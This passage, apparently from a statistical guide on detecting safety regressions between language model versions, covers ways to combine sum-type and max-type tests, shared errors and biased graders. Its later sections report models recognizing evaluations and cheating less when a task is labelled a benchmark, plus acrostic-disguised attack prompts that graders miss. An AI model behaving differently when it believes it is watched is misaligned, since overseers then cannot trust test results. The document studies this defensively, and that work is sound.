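The condition on λmin rules out the design described in the previous section, which adds 20 broad categories to the 100 original ones so that the maximum can pick up regressions at either level. For fixed numbers of changed outcomes in each category, each broad score is an exact weighted sum of the narrower scores within it, so λmin is zero. A simulated threshold for the maximum would still be valid, but the theorem would not justify treating that maximum as independent of the sum of squares.

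### One-sided tests and real counts

The theorem for squares applies to statistics that grow with improvements as well as regressions, so it does not directly cover the one-sided tests that suit a safety comparison, though other results cover some of them.

For the equal-weight sum and the largest signed score, Shi needs only the first two conditions in the table, joint normality, and a sum with nonzero variance, with no condition on the eigenvalues. The proof uses linear regression to predict the sum from the few scores under consideration, then subtracts the prediction. When the scores are jointly normal, the remainder is exactly independent of those few scores. Shi uses regression because every category may depend on every other, so the proof cannot simply leave out the dependent ones.

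This result allows categories to overlap. If five equally noisy categories make up a broad one, each has a correlation of about 0.45 with it, and no category's squared correlations add up to more than 2. Shi states the result for equal weights, but the same steps appear to work for any weights fixed in advance, including severity weights.

When the categories are independent and their scores have the same distribution, the sum of positive squares is an ordinary sum of independent terms, so the classical theorem applies. Dependent categories are harder, because neither the theorem of Feng and colleagues nor Shi's result for the equal-weight sum covers this statistic. Shi's general argument could be used to prove independence if each category depends on only a few others, but someone would first have to check its conditions for the sum of positive squares. Until then, an evaluator who uses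 this sum with dependent categories should simulate how the two tests behave together.

Real category scores are also not exactly normal, because they come from counts. Chen and colleagues replace normality with a weaker assumption, that the scores are independent and "sub-Gaussian", meaning roughly that extreme values are no more common than under some normal distribution. A category score based on fair coin tosses is sub-Gaussian for any number of tosses. Their theorem covers the sum of squares and more general quadratic expressions, and it also holds for the largest signed score.

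But the theorem also requires the extreme scores to keep growing as the number of categories increases. With 20 changed outcomes, a score cannot exceed √20, or 4.47, whereas the largest of a million normal scores is typically about 4.9. The number of changed outcomes per category must therefore grow with the number of categories for the theorem to hold. For a suite of 100, small counts are mainly a problem for each test's own threshold. They barely affect the relationship between the tests, since a single extreme score of about 3.5 moves the scaled sum by only 0.35.

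Other extensions allow heavier tails. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) describes sum-type and max-type statistics based on the directions of the observations instead of their sizes, which limits the influence of extreme observations. The two statistics are asymptotically independent if, among other conditions, dependence between variables is limited.

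The sum and the maximum can remain nearly independent when a regression is present, which makes the power of the combined test easier to calculate. Chen and colleagues prove this for certain sparse effects. In the invented suite, the dense regression raises every expected score by the same amount, so the correlation between S and M stays at 0.23. With the sparse regression, M is nearly always the score of the affected category, whose correlation with the sum is only about 0.1.

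## Combining the two tests into one decision

Running both tests on a suite gives two p-values, one from the sum of the category scores and one from the largest score, but the evaluator needs a single answer with a known false alarm rate. Feng, Liu and Ma, in *Testing for High-Dimensional White Noise*, point out that statistics with different kinds of distribution are hard to combine directly. That is the case here, because the sum is roughly normal and the maximum is skewed. The p-values are easier to combine because, if nothing has changed, each is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

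### Four combination rules

Let p(sum) and p(max) be the two p-values, and p(min) the smaller of them. Feng and colleagues base their combined test on p(min). If the two tests are independent, both p-values exceed a value *x* with probability (1 − *x*)², so the combined p-value is

p = 1 − (1 − p(min))²

For a false alarm rate α, the evaluator reports a regression when p(min) is at or below 1 − √(1 − α). When α is 5%, the threshold is 0.0253.

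Fisher's method, which Kübler and colleagues applied to the p-values of separate categories, also works with just these two. The statistic is −2 ln p(sum) − 2 ln p(max), and if the tests are independent it follows a chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. For two p-values the result has a simple form. With *w* as their product,

p = *w*(1 − ln *w*)

This falls to 5% when the product is 0.0087. Two p-values of 0.093 are enough for an alarm, although neither would be significant alone.

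A third rule comes from Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, who wanted a quick way to combine large numbers of correlated p-values in genetics. It turns each p-value into a variable with a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and averages them:

T = ½ tan(π(½ − p(sum))) + ½ tan(π(½ − p(max)))

p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

A small p-value contributes about 1/(πp) to this average, so one very small p-value dominates it. When both p-values are small, the combined p-value is close to their harmonic mean.

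The fourth rule replaces the formula with a simulation, using the same coin tosses as the simulated max-type test. For each round of tosses, the evaluator calculates the sum and the largest score, converts both to p-values and records the smaller one. If *k* of *R* rounds give a value at or below the real p(min), the combined p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*R* + 1). Both statistics come from the same tosses, so the simulation reproduces their dependence at the suite's actual size. The conversion to p-values can be approximate, as long as it is the same for the real and simulated results.

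The three formulas can disagree considerably.

| Rule | p-values 0.06 and 0.06 | p-values 0.001 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller p-value | 0.116 | 0.002 |
| Fisher | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| Cauchy | 0.060 | 0.002 |

In the first case, both tests give moderate evidence of a regression, and only Fisher's rule combines them into stronger evidence than either gives alone. In the second, one test gives strong evidence and the other gives none. All three rules raise an alarm, but the combined evidence under Fisher's rule is weaker than the strong result alone. The p-value from joint simulation depends on the suite; for the invented suite of 100 categories, it is about 0.113 in the first case and 0.002 in the second.

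### How much each rule relies on independence

The rule based on the smaller p-value barely depends on the two tests being independent. Without that assumption, the evaluator can use the Bonferroni correction for two tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0250 instead of 0.0253. Even if the two tests' false alarms never coincided, the 0.0253 threshold would give a false alarm rate of 5.06%. In the invented suite, where false alarms coincide slightly more often than independence implies, the rate is about 4.9%.

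Fisher's rule relies much more on the two p-values being independent. If they were always identical, the rule would raise an alarm whenever they were at or below 0.093, so its false alarm rate would be 9.3%. The real dependence is far weaker. With the equal-weight sum, the false alarm rate is about 6% for 100 categories and 7% for 12.

*Power-enhanced simultaneous test of high-dimensional mean vectors and covariance matrices* (2021) prefers Fisher's rule for combining two asymptotically independent tests because it has optimal Bahadur efficiency, which measures how fast the p-value shrinks as data accumulate. This is a good reason to use the rule in a very large suite, but in a suite of realistic size the evaluator should first find the rule's threshold by simulation.

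The Cauchy rule lies between these two. Liu and Xie note that T has exactly a Cauchy distribution both when the p-values are independent and when they are identical. For cases in between, they prove that the formula becomes accurate as the threshold gets stricter, whatever the correlations. The proof assumes two-sided p-values from scores of which each pair is jointly normal, and a sum and a maximum do not meet this condition. It also does not guarantee accuracy at 5%. In the invented suite, the false alarm rate is slightly above 5%.

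This tolerance of dependence is more useful with more than two tests. *Rank-Based Tests for Mutual Independence of High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2026) combines four p-values with equal weights. Three come from sums of the second, fourth and sixth powers of the scores, and one comes from the maximum. The three sums can depend strongly on each other, but the Cauchy formula doesn't require an estimate of that dependence.

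### Power in the invented suite

The combined test splits its 5% false-alarm rate between the two tests, so each has a stricter threshold than it would alone. Under the rule based on the smaller p-value, the threshold rises from 1.645 to 1.95 for the equal-weight sum and from 3.28 to 3.47 for the largest score.

The dense regression gives the sum a mean of 3, so it exceeds 1.95 with probability 0.85. Also testing the largest score raises the power to 0.86. The sparse regression gives one category an expected score of 5, which exceeds 3.47 with probability 0.94, and also testing the sum adds less than one percentage point to the power. The table compares the rules, using each formula's own threshold and assuming normal scores and independent categories.

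| Test | Dense regression | Sparse regression | Sparse regression, others slightly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum alone | 0.91 | 0.13 | below 0.01 |
| Largest score alone | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Smaller p-value | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Fisher | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Cauchy | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Compared with the better single test, the combined test loses about five percentage points of power against the dense regression and two against the sparse one. Choosing the wrong single test would lose about 80 points. To keep 80% power at the stricter thresholds, the sum test needs about 27% more prompts and the max test about 9% more, ignoring any help each gets from the other.

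The combined test sometimes has more power than either test alone. Feng, Liu and Ma derive the condition for this, assuming the tests remain independent when there is a real effect. When each test runs at half the false alarm rate, the weaker test must catch enough of the cases the stronger test misses to make up for the power the stronger test loses. For the dense regression, halving the rate to 2.5% lowers the sum-type test's power from 91% to 85%. The max-type test would have to catch about 41% of the cases the sum-type test then misses, but its power at 2.5% is 7%. The condition is easier to meet when both tests can detect the regression.

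The evaluator can also divide the 5% unequally. Giving 4% to the sum and 1% to the largest score yields power of about 0.90 against the dense regression and 0.91 against the sparse one. The test on the largest score loses little power because its threshold rises only to 3.72. This division requires no independence assumption, but the evaluator must fix it before seeing the results.

### When other categories improve

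The Cauchy rule does worst in the last column of the table, where one category gets much worse and the other 99 improve slightly. The sum is then typically about −2.5, so p(sum) is about 0.993. The tangent formula turns this p-value into a large negative number, which cancels much of the evidence from the largest score. To raise an alarm, p(max) must be about 0.005 or less, whereas 0.025 would be enough if p(sum) were 0.5.

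*Heavy-tailed distribution for combining dependent p-values with asymptotic robustness* (2021) calls this a "large negative penalty" and warns of substantial power loss. A p-value of exactly 1 counts as minus infinity, so no evidence from the other test can offset it. Other researchers have seen this problem in simulations. *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (2023) combined two one-sided p-values with strong negative correlation and found that only the Cauchy rule became too strict among those it tried. In *On the universal calibration of heavy-tailed combination tests* (2025), the Cauchy rule could still miss fairly strong effects when combining one-sided p-values.

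P-values near 1 are a bigger problem in safety testing than in many other applications. They are less common with squared scores, which grow with improvements as well as regressions. A one-sided safety test produces a p-value near 1 whenever an update improves most categories, and the published comparisons between model versions include several such updates.

The usual remedy is to limit the negative terms. The 2021 paper replaces any p-value above a chosen limit with the limit itself. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* sets a term to zero when its p-value is 0.5 or more. In the invented suite, setting these terms to zero raises the power in the last column from 0.80 to 0.93. It also changes the distribution of T. With independent p-values, the ordinary Cauchy threshold of 6.31 would give a false alarm rate of about 5.3%, so the threshold must rise to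 6.73 to keep the rate at 5%.

*Adaptive Test for High Dimensional Quantile Regression* (2025) cites earlier work in which the Cauchy rule had substantially more power than the smaller p-value. In the invented suite, the Cauchy rule's advantage is at most about one percentage point, and it does much worse when other categories improve. The smaller p-value is the better default for a safety suite because improvements in other categories barely affect it and the evaluator can see which of the two tests caused the alarm.

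### Simulations and data from other fields

Feng and colleagues tested the smaller-p rule on the standard problem of deciding whether the averages of many variables are all zero. They used 200 to 600 variables, 100 or 200 observations, three types of distribution and three patterns of correlation, which gives 54 combinations. With an intended false alarm rate of 5%, the combined test's actual rate ranged from 3.3% to 7.5% and averaged 5.3%.

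The deviations came mainly from the p-values being combined. With normally distributed data, the sum-type test raised too many false alarms, the max-type test often did too, and the combined test's false alarm rate averaged 6.2%. In Feng, Liu and Ma's work on testing for patterns over time, the max-type test raised too few. It used the theoretical limit for its threshold, and in simulations with normally distributed data its false alarm rate was only 0.2–2.2% instead of 5%. Their combined test, which used Fisher's rule, had a rate of 2.1–5.1%. They suggest correcting this with resampling, which takes more computation.

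Feng and colleagues measured power by spreading a fixed amount of signal over 1 to 20 of 200 variables. As the signal spread to more variables, the max-type test lost power and the sum-type test gained slightly. The combined test matched the max-type test when few variables were affected and came close to the sum-type test when many were. It also did better than two other methods designed for the same purpose.

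"Fixed" here means that the sum of the squared effects stayed the same, which suits the sum of squares that Feng and colleagues used. An equal-weight sum would instead grow as more variables were affected. In their design with 100 observations, one affected variable has an expected score of about 7.1, and 20 affected variables have expected scores of about 1.6 each, so the total rises from 7.1 to 31.6. If the variables were independent, the power of an equal-weight sum would rise from about 0.13 to 0.72. The simulation supports combining the two types of test, but its power figures do not apply to a one-sided safety comparison.

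Feng and colleagues then applied the tests to two real datasets, one dense and one sparse. The first contains monthly returns from 2005 to 2018 for 374 stocks in the S&P 500. The null hypothesis was that every stock earned the same, on average, as a risk-free investment. For each sample size, they drew 1,000 random sets of months and recorded how often each test rejected this hypothesis.

| Months sampled | Max-type | Sum-type | Combined |
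|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 70 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Most stocks had positive average returns, so the sum-type test usually did best, and the combined test was never more than five points behind it. These rates are only a rough guide to power, because the random samples overlap and stocks tend to rise and fall together.

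The second dataset covers 98 days of online sales by a phone retailer and its spending on 164 search keywords. Feng and colleagues tested whether spending on any keyword helped to explain revenue. The max-type test gave a p-value of 0.0056 and the sum-type test 0.143, which the smaller-p rule combined into 0.011. When they accounted separately for the two keywords most closely correlated with revenue, the max-type p-value became 0.21, the sum-type 0.13, and the combined 0.25. An evaluator using only the sum-type test would have missed the effect of those two keywords.

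### Compressed language models

The closest published use on language models is the accuracy study by Kübler and colleagues (ICLR 2026). They compared 17 variants of four models with the originals on five or six benchmarks, using the pooled test, the largest score and Fisher's method.

They report a degradation if any of the three p-values is below the chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the Bonferroni bound guarantees only that the false alarm rate is at most 15%, though it was usually lower in their simulations. They explain that because the three p-values depend on each other, "we cannot tightly combine them into a single p-value."

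Four of the 17 variants were the same model run again, on different hardware or with different software. None raised an alarm, and their twelve p-values were all above 0.56. This is reassuring, but four comparisons are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. Even if they were independent, seeing no alarms in four would be compatible with a true rate as high as 53%. They were not independent, because all four used the same original run. If that run scored slightly low by chance, all four variants would look good.

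The any-of-three rule flagged eight of the 13 compressed models. Applying the smaller-p rule to just the pooled test and the largest score flags the same eight. Its false alarm rate is about 5% for each model, while the any-of-three rule only guarantees a rate of at most 15%. The table shows five of the models, and its last two columns are calculated from the published p-values.

| Variant | Fall in accuracy (points) | Pooled test | Largest score | Smaller-p rule | Fisher's rule |
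|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unchanged rerun | −0.02 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | 0.79 | 0.00002 | 0.0009 | 0.00003 | below 0.00001 |
| Llama 70B, FP8-dynamic (an 8-bit format) | 0.20 | 0.063 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.042 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache | 0.29 | 0.0251 | 0.046 | 0.0496 | 0.009 |

The first Llama 8B model with 8-bit weights shows why an evaluator might want both tests. The strongest evidence of a loss came from two small benchmarks. The pooled test, which gives them little weight, found nothing significant, but the test based on the largest score gave a combined p-value of 0.027. The version with an 8-bit cache (the stored intermediate results that a model reuses while writing) had larger losses, mostly in the three biggest benchmarks, and both tests detected them easily.

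Fisher's rule would also have flagged the Llama 70B model in the FP8-dynamic format, with a p-value of 0.042. That result is unreliable because with five benchmarks the two tests are far from independent. MMLU-Pro accounts for most of the changed answers, so it dominates the pooled test, and when the largest score is high, it often comes from MMLU-Pro too. A rough correction for the dependence raises the p-value to about 0.07.

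Kübler and colleagues cite the model in the last row as evidence that their tests can detect a loss of only 0.3 points. Its pooled p-value of 0.0251 falls between the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0250 and the threshold of 0.0253 for independent tests. The combined test therefore raises an alarm only if we assume the two tests are independent, although that assumption should hardly matter.

### Combining the p-values by joint simulation

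Joint simulation avoids that problem and allows dependent p-values to be combined tightly. Kübler and colleagues already simulate coin tosses for every benchmark to find the p-value of the largest score. The evaluator can use the same tosses to calculate a pooled total and a Fisher statistic, then keep the smallest of the three p-values from each round. Comparing the smallest p-value from the real data with the simulated ones gives an any-of-three test with a false alarm rate of 5%.

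The published counts allow a close estimate of the two-test version's result. For the Llama 8B model with 8-bit weights, the smaller of the two p-values is 0.0136. If nothing had changed, the pooled test would give a p-value this small in about 1.3% of rounds, the largest-score test in about 1.4%, and both in about 0.2%. The combined p-value, which is the chance that at least one test gives a value this small, is therefore about 0.024, a little below the 0.027 from the formula.

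For the Llama 70B model with an 8-bit cache, the two tests overlap more, and the combined p-value is about 0.044. This is still only moderate evidence, especially since the study tested 17 variants, but the result no longer depends on the third significant figure of a threshold.

In the invented suite, joint simulation gains much less. With 100 categories of similar size, the sum and the maximum are nearly independent, and the simulated threshold for the smaller p-value is about 0.0257 instead of 0.0253. The power stays at about 0.86 and 0.94. The main benefit is being able to use small categories, severity weights, overlapping categories or Fisher's rule without working out a new formula for each. With 100,000 rounds, a combined p-value near 5% has a simulation error of about 0.07 percentage points, so a borderline result may need more rounds.

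Separate fair coin tosses are right when prompts change outcome independently, but if prompts or categories share errors, the evaluator has to resample whole groups of results together.

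## When errors are shared between categories

Two safety categories can be correlated in two ways, only one of which affects the false alarm rate. In the real-use figures that Williams and colleagues collected, hate and harassment both became more common with GPT-5.1, less common with GPT-5.2 and more common again with GPT-5.4. Both probably respond to the same changes in training, so their true safety levels move together from one model to the next.

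This pattern does not mean that their errors are correlated. In a comparison of two fixed versions, each category has a single true change, and the measured change is the true change plus a sampling error. To find the false alarm rate, an evaluator sets every true change to zero, which leaves only the errors. If the hate and harassment prompts have nothing in common and the evaluator samples every response separately, the errors are independent, however closely the two categories track each other across models. Correlations estimated from a leaderboard of past models are therefore the wrong ones for calculating the false alarm rate.

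What counts as an error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, treats a benchmark's prompts as a random sample of possible prompts, because otherwise the gap between two models on those prompts is a fixed quantity and needs no test. Some error remains even then if responses vary from run to run. A safety suite's prompts also stand for a much larger set of similar requests, so part of the error comes from which requests its designers happened to choose. When the same request appears in many categories, those categories share the error from choosing it.

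### Where shared errors come from

Attack templates can cause categories to share many errors. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, built a Chinese safety benchmark from 269 points in an internal safety policy. They wrote each point as a question and as a statement, which gave 538 base queries. They then disguised these queries with 21 methods, including acrostics, to get 8,877 attack prompts, an average of 33 per policy point. If an evaluator made each disguise a category, most categories would contain the same requests. An update that happened to handle a few of those requests badly would raise many category scores at once.

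Translated prompts have the same effect. Anthropic's results cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. If the prompts in each language are translations of one list, that list's quirks affect all seven categories for a policy area.

A single response can also count in several categories. Williams and colleagues regenerated the last reply in 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and graded each new reply for every category they tracked. A reply that insults someone for their religion could count as both hate and harassment, so one unlucky sample would affect both rates.

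Tests of agents can share tools as well as wording. In *Mind the GAP*, each of six professional domains has four or five mock tools, and all seven jailbreak scenarios in a domain draw on them. If a new version misreads one tool's description, that single error may make it fail several scenarios. Similarly, when test items continue the same conversation, a misleading detail early on can affect every continuation.

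Randomness in training matters only for claims about a training method. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* fine-tuned models on three "constitutions" (sets of written principles) and drew conclusions about the constitutions. Two training runs with the same constitution but different random seeds could produce models that differ in many categories. Because all the results from one run depend on the same seed, a claim about the method needs several runs. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model can ignore this source of error, because users will get that model.

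### How little correlation it takes

Suppose that every pair of categories in the invented suite has an error correlation of 0.1. The equal-weight statistic is the sum of the 100 scores divided by 10, so its variance is the total of all the entries in the correlation matrix divided by 100:

Var(S) = (100 × 1 + 9,900 × 0.1) / 100 = 10.9

The standard deviation is then 3.3 instead of 1. The usual threshold of 1.645 is only half a standard deviation above zero, so an unchanged suite exceeds it 31% of the time. The table gives the false alarm rates for other correlations, with each test at its usual 5% threshold and the combined test using the smaller p-value.

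| Error correlation between every pair | Variance of the sum | Sum-type test | Max-type test | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 12% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 6.0 | 25% | 4.9% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 31% | 4.8% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 30.7 | 38% | 3.8% | 36% |

The max-type test becomes slightly too strict, because 100 correlated scores are less likely to include an extreme value than 100 independent ones. The combined test has most of the sum-type test's excess false alarms.

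A correlation of 0.1 requires so little overlap that a person comparing two categories by eye would miss it. Suppose the categories apply different attack templates to the same 200 requests, and 20 outcomes change in each. By chance alone, about two requests would change in both categories, one in the same direction and one in opposite directions. If four changed in both, three in the same direction and one in opposite directions, the correlation would be (3 − 1)/20, or 0.1.

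Correlations are rarely equal for every pair. In general, the variance of the equal-weight statistic is the average row total of the correlation matrix. In the earlier example of 20 families of five categories, each row adds up to 3, which gives a false alarm rate of 17%.

The shared errors also undermine the usual rules for combining the two tests. With 100 categories and an error correlation of 0.1, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 10.9. The theorem of Feng and colleagues requires this eigenvalue to be much smaller than √*K* / ln *K*, which is 2.2 for *K* = 100. The correlation between the sum and the maximum also rises from 0.23 to about 0.64.

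Raising the sum's threshold to 5.4 would restore its 5% false alarm rate but cut its power against the dense regression from 0.91 to 0.23. Adding categories built from the same requests would raise the power to only about 0.24, even with an unlimited number of them, because the shared error does not average out. Adding new requests would help more, since each has its own random error.

Grouping related questions changed the conclusions on MMLU-Pro, an accuracy benchmark. Kotawala checked whether the benchmark was large enough to detect, with 80% power, the nine observed gaps between neighboring models in the top ten. Four gaps were too small to detect when all 12,032 questions were treated as independent, and six were too small when the questions were grouped into their 14 subjects. Two pairs that had seemed comfortably separated needed more than three times as many questions.

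### Flipping the version labels of whole groups

For the pooled test, a corrected standard error can be enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors when questions come in groups. The usual formula sums the squared error of each question. The clustered formula also adds the products of errors for every pair of questions in the same group, so a group of perfectly correlated questions counts as one observation.

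For a paired comparison, let D be the sum within a group of the differences *d* used earlier (+1 for a newly unsafe result, −1 for a newly safe one). The corrected pooled score is the sum of D over all groups divided by the square root of the sum of D². The ratio of the sum of D² to the sum of *d*² measures how much the grouping matters. It is about 1 if results within groups are unrelated, and would be about 10.9 if all 100 categories used the same requests with an error correlation of 0.1.

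An alternative is to fit a model with a random effect for each group. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that this model assumes every pair of questions within a group is equally correlated. If some groups consist of near-duplicates and others do not, the model uses a single compromise correlation for all of them, while the clustered formula still estimates the right variance directly from the data.

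Neither method gives the distribution of the largest category score or its relationship to the sum. An evaluator can get both by extending the earlier coin-toss simulation to whole groups:

1. Put all results that share a base request, a conversation or a tool state into one group, whatever categories they belong to.
2. For each group and category, add up the values of *d*. The category score is the sum of these totals over all groups, divided by the square root of the sum of their squares.
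3. Calculate the sum-type and max-type statistics from the real data.
4. Toss one fair coin for each group. If it lands heads, swap the labels "old version" and "new version" on every result in the group, which reverses the sign of all its totals. Recalculate both statistics.
5. Repeat step 4 at least 10,000 times. Rank the real and simulated values of each statistic to convert them to p-values, then find the combined p-value as in the earlier joint simulation.

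All the results in a group flip together, so the simulation reproduces the correlation between them and the evaluator does not have to estimate it. With an error correlation of 0.1, an equal-weight statistic of 3 would have a p-value of about 0.18, whereas the standard normal distribution would give 0.0013.

Items that share an error must be in the same group. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the question and the statement for each policy point express the same idea, so the safest choice is 269 groups for the 8,877 attack prompts. Outside evaluators would have trouble forming these groups because the public release gives each attack prompt's category and type of disguise but not the identifiers that link it to a base query. They would have to reconstruct the links from the text. Publishing a group number for each prompt would solve this without revealing anything about the policy.

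Grouping by base request also limits the conclusion to how the new version handles requests of this kind under the attack templates in the suite. To support a claim about untried templates, the analysis would have to treat the templates as a sample too.

### What the flips assume

The procedure assumes that groups are independent and that, if the new version is neither better nor worse, a group's pattern of changes is as likely as its mirror image. Equal unsafe rates guarantee this symmetry when each group contains a single safe-or-unsafe result, but not when groups are larger. Suppose an update adds one failure in nine out of every ten groups and prevents nine failures in the tenth. The average change is zero, but the mirror image of the tenth group, with nine new failures, never occurs. With hundreds of groups, the sum-type test would still be roughly right, because the flips reproduce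 the variance of the total. The max-type test could be wrong, because its most extreme score may depend on a handful of groups.

Having few groups is a more common problem. With *G* groups there are only 2^*G* ways to assign the labels, and groups with no changed outcomes do not add to that number. Five groups give 32 assignments, so a single test's p-value cannot fall below 3.1%, which is too high for the combined test to raise an alarm at the 5% level. Grouping the scenarios of *Mind the GAP* by domain, to account for their shared tools, would give six groups and a minimum p-value of 1.6%.

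Williams and colleagues used sign flips on only nine groups, one for each category of harmful content, to compare two ways of forecasting misbehavior. Simulated conversations gave better forecasts than difficult test prompts, with a p-value of 0.047, since 24 of the 512 possible sign patterns were at least as favorable to the simulation as the real data. An earlier analysis found only three such patterns, for a p-value of 0.006, but it contained an error that weakened the forecasts from test prompts. The researchers caution that the corrected result is not confirmatory, because they had already seen the outcomes.

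Standard errors do not solve the problem of having too few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that confidence intervals based on the normal approximation fail for grouped questions in small evaluations. Flipping keeps the false alarm rate correct if the symmetry holds, but a test with few groups will still miss most regressions. The best remedy is to write more base requests, even if that means using fewer templates on each.

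### Biased graders

Label flipping handles errors that are equally likely to favor either version, but it cannot remove a bias against one of them. If a grader mistakes the new version's longer refusals for unsafe responses, the resulting changes look exactly like a regression, and they look the same in every resample.

The sum-type test detects small shifts across the whole suite, whether they come from the model or the grader, so even a very small grader bias can cause a false alarm. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 2.0% of the old version's safe responses as unsafe and 2.7% of the new version's. In the invented suite, with independent errors, this would resemble the dense regression, and the equal-weight sum would usually raise an alarm. A bias of the same size in the other direction could hide a real dense regression.

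As Kaplan argued, a grader's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison unless the change falls within its blind spots. Adding graders may not help if they have the same blind spots. Yang and colleagues tested seven automated graders on their attack prompts, and both types of acrostic lowered the share of unsafe responses that each grader caught. If an update made a model more willing to write harmful acrostics, all seven would probably understate the regression.

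A grader that works well with one safety policy may also be unreliable with another. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded policies without changing their meaning and counted how many verdicts flipped. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the tested graders to rewording under one policy, but the most sensitive under a second, whose clauses followed a benchmark's list of risk categories. A developer therefore has to check a grader with the policy the grader will apply.

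The choice of grader can matter much more than the choice of statistical test. *SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee, ICML 2026) proposes a release check that applies an exact paired test to a fixed safety suite. Across ten pairs of model versions and 12 single-grader policies, the test rejected the new version in 56 of 120 decisions. Replacing the exact test with another paired test changed the decision in only one of 96 comparisons. In contrast, the number of graders that led to a rejection ranged from 0 to 11 of the 12, depending on the pair.

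Some of that range must reflect real differences between the pairs, since some updates are worse than others. But the 12 graders never all blocked the same pair, so a developer who wanted to release a particular model could always have found a grader that would not block it. A single very lenient grader could explain this, so the counts do not show how evenly the graders split.

Han and colleagues also had five people label 300 cases without knowing the graders' verdicts. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.82 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Comparing their labels with the graders' showed that some policies were "stable-but-uninformative". A grader that calls nearly everything safe will give the same answer every time, so consistency alone is not evidence of accuracy.

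### Models that recognize tests

A model that behaves differently in tests can also shift the results in every category at once. Most current models can tell when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues gave full transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. They classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of transcripts from real conversations.

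Recognizing a test may affect two versions of a model differently, which would distort a comparison between them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment, run over a couple of days, that gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a sentence that called the task part of a benchmark of agent behavior lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The newer version's rate was therefore 23 percentage points lower without the sentence and 46 points lower with it. The experiment used a single task, but it shows that one line of a prompt can double the apparent effect of an update.

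Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in OpenAI's evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed its results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose had the largest gaps between tests and real use. If a new version misidentifies the purpose of evaluations more often than the old one, the comparison may show a regression that users would never see.

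How often evaluation awareness affects behavior also differs between versions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found internal evidence that the model regarded the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

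How often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how often it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by the think tank IAPS, cites UK AI Security Institute results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who relied on such mentions would have concluded that recognition had fallen.

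More realistic prompts reduce the problem. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use. An evaluator with a conventional suite can instead run both versions with different statements of the test's purpose. If the difference between the versions changes with the stated purpose, at least part of the apparent regression or improvement is a reaction to the test.

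### Checking the measurement

Comparing the old version with itself shows whether the testing process creates differences on its own. The evaluator runs the whole suite on it twice and labels one run "new". The time between runs and the changes of hardware, tools and grader service match those in the real comparison. The four unchanged reruns in the quantization study by Kübler and colleagues were checks of this kind.

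The size of the sum-type statistic in these checks is more informative than the number of alarms. If errors are independent, the equal-weight statistic should have a standard deviation of about 1, and at least one of five separate comparisons would give a value beyond ±2.5 only 6% of the time. If shared errors raised the standard deviation to 3.3, this would happen 95% of the time. Five separate comparisons require ten runs of the suite, but a developer can reuse the results for later updates if the process stays the same.

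Passing this check does not make it safe to toss a separate coin for each prompt. An updated model may be equally safe on average but handle some base requests better and others worse under every template, which correlates the results of prompts that share a base request. Comparing the old version with itself cannot reveal this correlation, because both runs handle every request the same way apart from random variation. The check also cannot detect a grader that is biased against the new version's style, or a new version that is better at recognizing tests.

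A similar check can compare a simulated environment with the real one. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own past conversations and compared the results with its record in real use. The model and the conversations were the same, so any systematic difference had to come from the simulation. They estimate that a perfectly faithful simulation would have reduced their largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 from a factor of 21 to about 2.5.

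To check for grader bias, the evaluator can grade both versions' responses again with a model from another developer. If the sum-type test raises an alarm with only one of the graders, the evidence for a regression depends on the choice of grader. If it raises an alarm with both, the graders may still share a bias, as the results with acrostics show.

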